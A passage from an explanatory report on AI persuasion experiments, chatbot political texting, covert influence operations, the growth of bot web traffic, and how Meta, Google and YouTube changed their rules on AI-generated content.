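| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to have come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Altman's forecast has therefore come true for typed conversation between strangers, mainly because the AI can produce far more claims than a person can type. People were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people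 felt their partner had made things up.

The AI also outperformed professional fundraisers in a separate experiment, in which people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 7.

Most of these effects faded. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. A campaign that wanted to change votes this way would have to talk to people shortly before an election, or repeatedly, though the study didn't test whether repetition works.

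Together these experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can change what people say they think, at least for a while. But they are not fully independent, because Hackenburg led three of them, and Lin and Rand worked on both of the December 2025 papers. Most of the evidence also comes from people paid to take online surveys.

### Who stays for the conversation?

Paid participants give a chatbot their attention, which a campaign can't count on. In the debater study, they earned about £12 an hour, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee warned that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most. The referee added that distraction and cynicism could weaken the effect in a real campaign.

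However, participants in the *Science* study stayed for an average of seven exchanges, even though they could leave after two without losing their fee. People seem willing to continue once they start talking. Getting them to start is harder, and who sent the message may also matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. The same may be true of a campaign's chatbot, which is openly biased.

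Before Wisconsin's supreme court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The messages came from a virtual assistant, built with the company Convos, that favoured the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 people replied, or about 1%.

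Suppose all 10,000 had a full conversation and each one worked as well as those in Lin's experiments. The chatbot would have gained about 210 votes at the rate for Harris (2.1 percentage points) or about 720 at the rate for Poilievre (7.2 points), in a race that Taylor won by a large margin. An ad seen by the same 1.1 million people could match the higher figure by changing one vote in every 1,500. This is only an illustration, since the people who reply to a political text are unlikely to be typical and the text itself may remind others to vote. But it shows how a method that is very persuasive in each conversation can still have a small total effect.

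Other vendors describe similar response rates. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Javaid (2026) reports figures from the company Vector Political, which said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. According to the company, 5% to 10% of recipients respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which is 0.5% to 2% of all recipients.

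The business is growing anyway. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July had reached about half of its 2026 target of 100. A person usually writes the opening text, and the AI takes over when somebody answers. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must say in their first message that the recipient is texting with a virtual assistant. The Wisconsin chatbot introduced itself as a virtual assistant. Vendors told Javaid that their clients prefer not to talk about the practice, partly because nobody knows how voters will react.

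Some of the sharpest criticism comes from within the political texting industry. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, considers it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive groups, fears that people will trick a chatbot into saying something horrific in a candidate's voice. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, thinks overuse has already ruined political texting and doubts that AI is the way to fix it.

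A persuader wouldn't need to send texts if people were already talking to its chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people start conversations with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company that trains a chatbot can decide which positions it will argue for, so it could have far more influence than any campaign that pays to use one. Chatbots can also influence people without anyone intending it. In 2024 the Utah political consultant Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT whom a "MAGA Republican" should vote for. It recommended a candidate on the grounds that Trump had endorsed them, which was false, as Deseret News (2026) reports. By October 2025 Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

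### Covert persuasion

A team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts so they could tailor the argument.

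Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The researchers reported in a draft paper that their AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. This is the closest thing to a test of AI persuasion on people who weren't paid to read the messages. But these people had come to the forum to have their views challenged, so they are very unlike voters who receive an unwanted text.

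The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Users were furious, and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Most of the anger was about the deception and lack of consent. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. A year later, campaigns were using chatbots on far more people, though the Wisconsin campaign disclosed that it was using one.

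Propagandists have used AI too, mostly without reaching many people. In its first report on such use, in May 2024, OpenAI described five influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. It rated none of them above the second of six levels of impact. In April 2025 Anthropic described a firm that used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake political personas on social media for paying clients. None of the firm's posts went viral. Goldstein and colleagues had expected this kind of propaganda for hire.

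In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a Russian operation that did better than the Iranian one with the seven invented journalists, which it disclosed at the same time. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) reports that the Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to issue denials. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media drew little attention. In both operations, ChatGPT helped most by supplying material for older kinds of deception. Neither seems to have depended on the long, factual conversations that worked in the experiments.

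These disclosures can't show how common covert persuasion is. A company sees only the operations it catches on its own models, and it can't tell whether they changed readers' minds. Operators who run an open model on their own computers won't appear in its reports. Influence operations may also now hold two-way conversations with members of the public. The debater study cites a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic as evidence of this.

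### The ability is proven, but the effect is not yet known

People could reasonably worry less about synthetic content after seeing it do little damage in an election, but alarm about AI persuasion began to fade before the best evidence had arrived. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangerous abilities it tracks, eight months before the *Science* and *Nature* papers came out. That October, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) called the widespread fear that AI would manipulate the 2024 election "rather quaint". That was a fair judgement about 2024, but Convos only launched in 2025, so we can infer little from 2024 about chatbots like the one in Wisconsin. In April 2026, Dietram Scheufele, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was already calling such chatbots part of a "new normal of campaigning".

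The outcome for this harm is "not yet known", because nobody has shown that it has happened. There is no good evidence that AI argument has changed an election result or shifted a large population's opinions, and the response rates suggest that texting campaigns have had small effects. Everyday use of general-purpose chatbots could matter more, but its effect on public opinion is much less certain. If a harm had been shown, the fading attention and looser rule would be enough to call it accepted without being resolved.

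Campaigns could answer part of the question. A campaign planning to text a million voters could leave out a random tenth, then compare the two groups' turnout in public voting records and survey both about whom they voted for.

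## How did automated traffic come to be an ordinary part of the internet?

The chatbot that texted voters in Wisconsin was a bot, but so is the program that indexes pages for Google. The word lumps together three separate problems:

- **Fake accounts** post, follow and like on social media while posing as people.
- **Malicious traffic** comes from programs that copy a site's contents without permission (scraping), try stolen passwords on login pages, hoard tickets or run up fake views of adverts.
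- **Crawlers and agents** work for search engines and AI services. A crawler collects pages in bulk, for instance to train a model. An agent visits sites to carry out a task for one user.

Between 2016 and 2018, people worried about fake accounts and malicious traffic. Fake accounts became a political scandal after the 2016 US election because Russian operatives had used them. Imperva's *Bot Traffic Report 2016* discussed ticket-buying bots and Mirai, a malicious program that criminals had just used in one of the most damaging attacks yet on websites. In 2018 New York magazine asked how much of the internet was fake. YouTube engineers feared that fake views would become so common that their detection software would start treating real views as fake. Few people worried about crawlers. Those who had heard of them knew them as the part of a search engine that finds pages.

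The "dead internet theory" took these worries much further. In 2021 an anonymous post on an obscure forum claimed that bots and algorithmically selected content had displaced most human activity online, and that the US government was using AI to deceive the world. There is no good evidence for the government plot, but the claim about bots spread widely after The Atlantic covered it that September. In September 2025 Sam Altman remarked that a lot of Twitter accounts now seemed to be run by language models.

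People who find the theory plausible often cite Imperva's 2016 finding that bots made 52% of visits to websites, but that figure doesn't measure how much bots posted. The busiest bot in the report belonged to Facebook's mobile app, which fetched web pages so that people could read them inside the app.

### Bots were already the majority in 2012

Imperva, a security company that Thales now owns, has the longest record of automated traffic, but the two series it has published don't agree. The older series starts with the figures in Imperva's *Bot traffic is up to 61.5% of all website traffic* (2013), and the newer one appears in Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026).

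| Year | Bot share, older series | Bot share, current series |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 51% | – |
| 2013 | 61.5% | – |
| 2015 | 48.5% | 46% |
| 2016 | 51.8% | 39% |
| 2017 | – | 42% |
| 2018 | – | 38% |
| 2019 | – | 37% |
| 2020 | – | 41% |
| 2021 | – | 42% |
| 2022 | – | 47% |
| 2023 | – | 50% |
| 2024 | – | 51% |
| 2025 | – | 53% |

The two series differ by almost 13 points for 2016, probably because the current one began at a different company, the bot-protection firm Distil Networks. In the 2016 talk *Beyond Blind Defense*, Essaid gave a bot share of 46% from Distil, which matches the current series for 2015. Imperva announced in 2019 that it was buying Distil (SiliconANGLE, *Imperva acquires bot defense startup Distil Networks*, 2019), and it seems to have adopted Distil's figures for earlier years.

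The change of series has made an old finding look new. Imperva's *2025 Bad Bot Report* said that bots had overtaken people "for the first time in a decade", but Imperva had reported a bot majority for 2016. ITPro's *Bad bots are on the rise* described the 49.6% bot share for 2023 as the highest since Imperva began monitoring in 2013, but Imperva had published a figure of 61.5% for 2013.

In the current series, the bot share has risen every year since 2019, and "bad" bots doubled from 20% of traffic in 2016 to 40% in 2025. The older series is harder to read as a trend because the sample kept changing. The 2013 figure covered 20,000 sites and the 2016 figure 100,000. Imperva's *2015 Bot Traffic Report* (2015) left out sites with fewer than ten human visitors a day. All the sites belonged to Imperva's customers. Ian Brown of Oxford University told the BBC, about the 2013 report, that these customers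 "may or may not be representative of the wider web."

### The announcement of June 2026

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, sees far more of the internet's traffic. In June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic online for the first time. Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, gives the split as 57.5% bots to 42.5% humans.

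That figure covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. Cloudflare's own data put bots at about a third of requests of all types. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* accuses Prince of picking the higher number to help sell a service that charges crawlers. "Lying" is a strong word for a figure that is correct for web pages, but the coverage soon left out that it applied only to them. NBC News, for example, ran the headline "Bot web traffic has overtaken human web traffic, data shows", which Cloudflare's *Recent news* page lists.

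The "first time" claim is wrong even for web pages. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reported that non-AI bots made half of all HTML requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people did. People made an average of 43.5% of these requests over the year, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, which leaves 56.5% for bots, a point below the figure that made news six months later.

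| Company | Period | Bot share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperva | 2025 | 53% | Traffic to the sites and apps it protects |
| Cloudflare | 2025 | 56.5% | Requests for HTML |
| Cloudflare | June 2026 | 57.5% | Requests for HTML |
| Cloudflare | July–September 2025 | 30.1% | Requests of every type |
| Cloudflare | July–September 2026 | 35.5% | Requests of every type |
| Fastly | January 2026 | 49% | Requests on its network |

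The Fastly figure comes second-hand from AI CERTs, and the two figures for all requests come from TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). Imperva's share is high partly because companies buy its protection for login pages, checkouts and other places that attackers target. Cloudflare's bot share also varied by country in June 2026, from 11.8% in Mexico to 76.6% in Singapore, which has many data centres.

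Each of these companies also has to guess which visitors are bots, and may change how it does so. Cloudflare's figure for the bot share of worldwide traffic jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September 2026, and its figures for the United States, Germany and Singapore rose the same day. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in classification, since bot activity is unlikely to have increased in unrelated countries all at once.

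All three companies sell protection against bots, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming numbers, even if those numbers are accurate. It also affects what they call an attack. Imperva reported that the "AI-driven attacks" it blocked rose from 2 million a day in 2024 to 25 million in 2025, but according to a footnote, it also expanded its coverage of AI bots that year. Nearly half of the 2024 attacks were requests that broke rules written by Imperva's own customers, and such a rule may simply bar AI crawlers.

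### One shopper in a thousand

One bot can visit far more websites than one person, so a large bot share of traffic doesn't show how many of the people online are fake. TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says* reports an example from Prince in which someone shopping for a camera might visit five websites, but an agent doing the same job will often visit 1,000 times as many.

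Suppose 1,000 people want a camera and one of them uses an agent. The other 999 open five pages each, or 4,995 in total, and the agent opens 5,000. Suppose also that a person's browser makes 19 more requests per page to fetch pictures, fonts and scripts, while the agent fetches only the text.

| What is counted | People | Bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers, by who does the browsing | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
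| Requests for HTML | 4,995 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Requests of every type | 99,900 | 5,000 | 5% |
| Reviews read, if people wrote them all | All | None | 0% |

So the bot share for the same afternoon of shopping can be 0%, 0.1%, 5% or 50%, depending on the measure. Cloudflare's two figures probably differ for the same reason, since people load far more pictures than crawlers do.

The share of visits made by bots also varied widely between sites. In 2016, bots made 93.3% of the visits to sites with ten or fewer human visitors a day. At that rate, a site with ten human visitors would get about 140 bot visits, mostly because crawlers and attackers visit every site they can find, however obscure. On the busiest sites in the 2015 report, the bot share was only 39.7%.

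The dead internet theory is about the bottom row of the table, and traffic figures can't test it. Counts of AI-written pages are a better test, but they don't include fake accounts.

### How bots became products

Bots produced most traffic in 2025, but AI bots accounted for only a small part of it. They made 4.2% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network, and Googlebot, which collects pages for both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reported that AI bot activity had grown by 300% in a year but was still about 1% of bot traffic on the company's network.

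Prince attributed the June figure to agents. Cloudflare's data provide little support for this explanation, since visits made at a user's request were only 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, while training accounted for 48%. But those visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, and an agent that uses an ordinary browser may not be identified as AI. Thales thinks most AI-driven automation goes unidentified in this way.

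AI agents have changed what people use bots for. In December 2016 the United States banned the use of bots to get around ticket sellers' limits. Ten years later, companies promote software that shops for its owner. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in its first month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

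The ticket law is still compatible with these products because it forbids evading the seller's rules, not buying through software. But the products do mean that a site can no longer assume automated traffic is unwanted, since a shop that blocks every bot will turn away paying customers.

Meta had less success turning fake accounts into products. One of its executives said the company expected AI characters to "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do", with their own profile pictures and posts. The remark revived talk of the dead internet in January 2025, and Meta soon removed its existing AI accounts.

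Security companies have changed how they describe automated traffic. Thales now lists agents as a third category beside good bots and bad bots, and writes of "the normalization of AI-driven automation within internet infrastructure". It says that activity that would once have looked anomalous is increasingly "treated as expected behavior". Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) advises companies to manage all automation according to its purpose instead of trying to block bots simply for being bots. The advice is sensible, but it also serves a commercial interest, because managing all automation is a larger product than blocking bots. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) describes a forecast in which Cloudflare has a similar interest. Its chief financial officer told investors in August that bots could one day generate 1,000 times as much traffic as people.

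### Telling wanted bots from unwanted ones

Sites have long used a text file, robots.txt, to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages. Belson likens it to a "keep out" sign because crawlers can ignore it. The crawlers that sites most often ban outright belong to AI companies. Sites seldom ban Googlebot outright, presumably because they would disappear from Google's search results as well as its training data.

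More sites now refuse crawlers. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network that ended in a "4xx" error rose from 10.2% to 35.8%, and the share that succeeded fell from 80.5% to 49.2%. A 4xx error can mean that the site refused the request or that the page doesn't exist, but missing pages are unlikely to explain so large a change in one year.

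Identifying the visitor is harder. Cloudflare keeps a list of "verified" bots that its staff approve by hand, and some agents now sign their requests cryptographically, so a site can check who runs them but not what they will do next. Older defences can flag even honest agents as suspicious, and in 2025 more than 10% of the sessions in which an AI tool fetched something for a user triggered Thales' rules for bad bots.

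Once a site can recognise a crawler and refuse it, it can also charge. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that Prince has been urging publishers to do this, and Brady's *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (2026) reports that in September he was still pressing AI companies to pay. The argument for payment is that search engines copied pages but sent readers back, while AI companies send back far fewer readers for each page they copy. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's crawlers read about five pages for every visitor Google referred. The ratio was 309 for OpenAI, 988 for Anthropic and 1,083 for Perplexity. These ratios change a lot (Anthropic's had been 5,143 a quarter earlier), but all three are far above Google's. Charging works only on crawlers that identify themselves and whose operators care about their reputation, so it doesn't reach scrapers that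 pass for people.

The remaining option is to check that a visitor is human, usually with a CAPTCHA, a small test that software is supposed to fail. TechnologyChecker found Google's version, reCAPTCHA, on 3.6 million of the 29.9 million business sites it examined, and some form of bot defence on 19% of them. Finance companies were only slightly more likely than average to have one and retailers slightly less, so most sites seem to install a CAPTCHA out of habit. Imperva's 2025 report warned that AI-driven bots solve CAPTCHAs "with high accuracy". A CAPTCHA that did stop bots would also stop a software agent acting for a customer.

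Social sites have the same problem with fake accounts. Reddit began charging for access to its data in 2023, which gave it more control over who could copy its users' posts but didn't stop bots from posting. Digg, a once-popular link-sharing site, reopened to the public in January 2026 under Digg co-founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian. Rose had hoped to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let people prove they are real without saying who they are. Digg closed after two months and blamed, among other things, an "unprecedented bot problem". It came back in May as an AI news aggregator.

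One older defence did work. Programs that planted links in comment sections fell from 2% of traffic in Imperva's 2012 data to 0.5% in 2013 and 0.1% in 2015. People ran them because links raised a site's position in search results, and from April 2012 Google penalised sites that used them. Imperva credits Google for the decline, and the timing fits. Google didn't need to identify the bots, because the penalty removed the reason for running them. It is hard to see who could do the same for stolen passwords or training data, which are valuable in themselves.

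### Who pays for the bots?

Automated traffic gives AI companies training data and saves time for people who use agents, but much of the burden falls on website owners, who pay for the computing power to answer every request. Imperva also lists slower service and distorted statistics. For example, a shop may mistake a price-checking bot for a surge in demand. Publishers lose out when a chatbot answers a question from their pages and the reader never visits. Advertisers pay for ads that nobody saw, and other internet users spend time proving they are human.

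The people who deal with malicious traffic have not come to accept it. Thales counted 70% more attempts to take over customers' accounts in July 2025 than a year earlier, and 46% of the year's incidents were in financial services. Stealing accounts is still a crime and companies are still buying defences, so "still alarming" fits best. Thales sells those defences, however, which is a reason for caution about the trend it reports. Link spam is the exception and counts as resolved.

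AI crawlers still alarm publishers, at least. They were a minor concern in 2016, and sites have since become much stricter with them rather than coming to accept them.

People have accepted agents more readily than any other bots. Sites are loosening their rules to let agents in, and millions of people have chosen to use one. It is not yet known whether this is harmful, because the agents are only months old and an extra visit from a real customer's agent may cost a shop less than the sale is worth.

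The outcome for fake accounts, the kind of bot people feared most in 2016, is "not yet known" for a different reason. Companies that measure traffic count requests, so a fake account that posts once and fools 10,000 people adds almost nothing to their totals.

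## How have online platforms changed their rules on AI-generated content?

Platforms that rank or host other people's work can remove synthetic content, label it, show it to fewer people, stop paying for it or leave it alone. The table sorts the main changes at three companies into tighter, looser and reframed. A "reframed" rule is one that the company described differently without changing much of what it covered.

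| Date | Platform | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Google Search | Rewards quality "however it is produced" | Reframed |
| 2024 | YouTube | Creators must disclose realistic AI content | Tighter |
| March 2024 | Google Search | Bans mass-produced pages meant to game rankings, whoever or whatever wrote them | Tighter |
| April 2024 | Meta | Labels deepfakes instead of removing them, and covers more kinds of media | Looser penalty, wider scope |
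| July 2024 | Meta | "Made with AI" label becomes "AI info" | Reframed |
| September 2024 | Meta | Label for AI-edited content moves into a menu | Looser |
| January 2025 | Meta | Ends third-party fact-checking in the US | Looser |
| July 2025 | YouTube | "Repetitious" content becomes "inauthentic" content | Reframed |
| May 2026 | YouTube | Labels become more prominent, and software adds missing ones | Tighter |
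| July 2026 | YouTube | Names three kinds of video that can't earn advertising money | Tighter |
| Mid-to-late 2026 | Meta | Profiles of AI-generated people need a label or lose reach | Tighter |
| December 2026 | Meta | Unlabelled realistic AI content loses recommendations | Tighter |
| December 2026 | YouTube | Plans to stop paying for fully AI-generated music | Tighter |

Only Meta loosened its rules on AI-generated content, and it did so between April 2024 and January 2025. Every change listed for 2026 makes the rules stricter. The list doesn't show how well platforms enforce their rules, and their record of enforcing the ones on labels is poor.

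### Google's reversal was mostly a change of tone

In April 2022, John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, said that AI-written text was automatically generated content and that "we would consider that to be spam", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says AI Generated Content Is Against Guidelines*. He said that how people used the tools made no difference, because "currently it's all against the webmaster guidelines." Ten months later, Google (2023) announced that it rewarded good content "however it is produced" and that appropriate use of AI did not break its rules.

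The Decoder's *Google won't penalize AI content, introduces new AI content guidelines* treated this as an inevitable change of position, since Google was about to put AI-written answers at the top of its own search results. Google told the site that the post was "just a reiteration and clarification" of what it had said before.

The written rule barely changed between 2022 and 2023, which partly supports Google. Search Engine Land's *Google doesn’t want your AI-generated SEO spam content* reproduced it in full in April 2022. The rule allowed Google to act against automatically generated text "intended to manipulate search rankings and not help users", and the 2023 post used essentially the same test. But Mueller had described the rule as stricter than it was, so a site owner who had believed him in 2022 would reasonably have concluded in 2023 that Google had relaxed it.

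Google made a more substantial change in March 2024. In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), it replaced its rule on automatically generated content with one on "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help readers. The rule now applies whether software, people or both wrote the pages. Google explained that it isn't always clear whether automation alone produced a low-quality page. Mueller had similarly said in 2022 that he couldn't claim Google was able to tell AI text from human text.

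To enforce a ban on AI text, Google would have had to identify that text, which it didn't claim it could do. A ban would also have caught useful pages while letting companies pay people to write thousands of worthless ones. The new rule avoids both problems, and Google's current spam policies still list generative AI as the first example of a way to break it. In May 2026, Google clarified that the same policies cover its AI-written answers. PPC Land notes that this clarification added no new rules.

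Graphite found that AI-generated articles mostly don't appear in Google's results, as one would expect if this approach worked. The finding doesn't prove that it did, because Google's ordinary ranking systems might have kept out the same articles without the new rule.

### Meta stopped removing deepfakes for being deepfakes

Meta, then called Facebook, banned some deepfakes in January 2020. It removed videos that AI had altered in a way that would lead an ordinary viewer to think someone in them had said something they hadn't. The ban did not cover parody or misleading videos edited without AI.

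In May 2023 a Facebook user posted real footage of President Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers, edited to loop one moment so that it suggested inappropriate touching. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule because nobody had used AI to alter it. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Board then recommended labelling misleading media instead of removing it.

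Meta announced in April 2024 that it would label AI-generated video, images and audio. Its 2020 ban on deepfakes had covered only video. From July, it would no longer remove a video merely for being a deepfake, although it would still remove one that broke another rule, such as those on voter interference or harassment. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Plans A Less Punitive AI-Generated Content Policy* attributes the change largely to concern for freedom of expression. That concern is serious, because most synthetic content isn't deceptive, and a platform that deletes everything altered by a machine will delete a lot of jokes and art. But Meta replaced a narrow rule against deception with a broad disclosure rule, which people who want to deceive are the least likely to follow.

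### The trouble with "Made with AI"

Meta's first label, "Made with AI", lasted about two months. Meta's software looked for markers that image tools leave in a file, but photo editors such as Photoshop left them even when a photographer had used an AI feature for a small repair, so the label began to appear on real photographs. This surprised many creators, according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study that Meta itself submitted. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July. In September it moved the label into a menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on wholly AI-generated content. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) described the aim as making the label less penalising for people who had adjusted a real photo.

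Meta had a good reason. A platform that labels a genuine photograph "Made with AI" is publishing a false statement and, like the liar's dividend, giving viewers a reason to dismiss real evidence. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made readers trust and share headlines less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Labels on every retouched photo would also soon become meaningless.

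The remedy still had drawbacks. The September change put the label for AI-edited content in a menu, whether the edit removed a speck of dust or added a weapon to somebody's hand. The wording "AI info" also meant people had to tap the label to learn what AI had done, and hardly anyone does. Over 29 days in October 2024, Instagram displayed AI labels more than 1 trillion times, and users tapped or otherwise acted on them about 60 million times, by Meta's count. That is about one action for every 17,000 views, compared with about one in 15,000 on Facebook. Many people may have found the two words enough, but almost nobody opened the details behind them.

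In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme, in which outside organisations rated posts and Meta showed the ones rated false to fewer people. It replaced the programme with notes written by users. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. The change removed one of the few ways Meta could limit the reach of a deceptive video in the US if the video broke no rule, though it wasn't specifically about AI.

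### A fake attack on Haifa

The fact-checking programme continued elsewhere, but one case suggests that it couldn't make up for weak labelling. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page run by a user in the Philippines and presented as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The post drew more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that the video was AI-generated. Six users reported it, but neither Meta nor a fact-checker reviewed it. The page was eligible to earn money through one of Meta's payment schemes.

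The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* (March 2026) explains that a video received even the ordinary "AI info" label only if the uploader admitted using AI or if the case reached Meta's content policy team, which rarely happened. The Board ruled that Meta should have applied its stronger "High Risk AI" label to the video under review. Meta investigated the accounts behind the page only after the Board asked about them, and then disabled three.

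The Board made seven recommendations. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by the Board's co-chair Khaled Mansour, summarises Meta's reply of May 2026. Meta declined to write a separate standard for AI content, considered another recommendation already covered and said it was partly carrying out three, including better detection. It was still assessing whether the other two were feasible. One of those was to publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI content.

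On 2 December 2026, Meta announced penalties for posting realistic AI-generated content without a label on Facebook and Instagram. People must now label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. If Meta detects an unlabeled post, it limits the post's reach until the creator adds a label or wins an appeal, and it stops recommending accounts that repeatedly fail to label such content. Meta previously required labels for realistic video and audio but not for images, so *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (EconoTimes, 2026) correctly describes the rule for still images as new.

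In May, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label and promised that using it would not affect an account's reach. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that later in the year, Instagram told accounts built around an AI-generated person to add an "AI-generated profile" label or it would stop recommending them.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects the December rule to produce more false positives, the problem that led Meta to soften its labels in 2024. Meta has tried to limit these errors by exempting minor edits and offering a review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule, because it already leaves up so much AI-generated material about fake veterans and faith healers.

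### YouTube went after the money

YouTube has focused more on what people can earn from their videos than on what they may post. In July 2025 it changed its rule against "repetitious" videos to one against "inauthentic" videos and specified that this included mass-produced ones. YouTube called this a "minor update" because such content had never been eligible for payment.

The July 2026 version was more specific, excluding channels that upload large amounts of low-quality, repetitive video, emotionally manipulative video, or video in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026). Pal (2026), in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*, stresses that YouTube did not ban AI. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports that YouTube had by then terminated 16 channels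 with a combined 4.7 billion views. People who make their own videos but never appear on camera complained that the crackdown was hurting them too.

In December YouTube announced a plan to stop paying for fully AI-generated tracks, in order to "reduce the spread of low quality tracks", as quoted in Stereogum's *YouTube Demonetizes AI Music* (2026). Tidal, a smaller streaming service, had banned AI music altogether the month before. Under YouTube's plan, even a good song will earn nothing on the site if it is fully AI-generated, although Google, which owns YouTube, judges a page in its search engine by quality, "however it is produced".

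Withholding money makes sense against slop because most people who mass-produce it want the income. Google's penalty for link spam worked in the same way. Withholding money does little to stop propagandists, political campaigns or fraudsters, who don't need a share of the advertising revenue.

Other platforms have made similar moves:

- X has had a rule against deceptive synthetic media since 2020, when it was Twitter. In March 2026 it said it would suspend creators from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI videos of armed conflict without disclosing it.
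- Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed, and TikTok's shopping arm restricted AI-generated content in livestreams, according to Gamble, in *Instagram Updates Its AI-Generated Profile Label and Limits Recommendations for Undisclosed Profiles*.
- LinkedIn added an option to report a post because it "seems like AI slop", Gamble adds.
- Pinterest and TikTok introduced settings in late 2025 that let people see less AI-generated content.

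The same companies also produce AI-generated content. Meta launched Vibes, a feed made up entirely of short AI-generated videos, in September 2025, and YouTube gives its creators Google's video generator. This may explain why their rules focus on realistic fakes and mass production. Meta's December rule doesn't apply to obviously unreal videos, such as the soap operas about animated fruit that were popular in 2026. The exemption is defensible, since nobody would mistake these videos for news footage. But it means that Meta's labelling rules don't address slop unless it looks realistic, and Meta has little reason to extend them because it runs its own AI video feed.

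### How much AI content gets a label?

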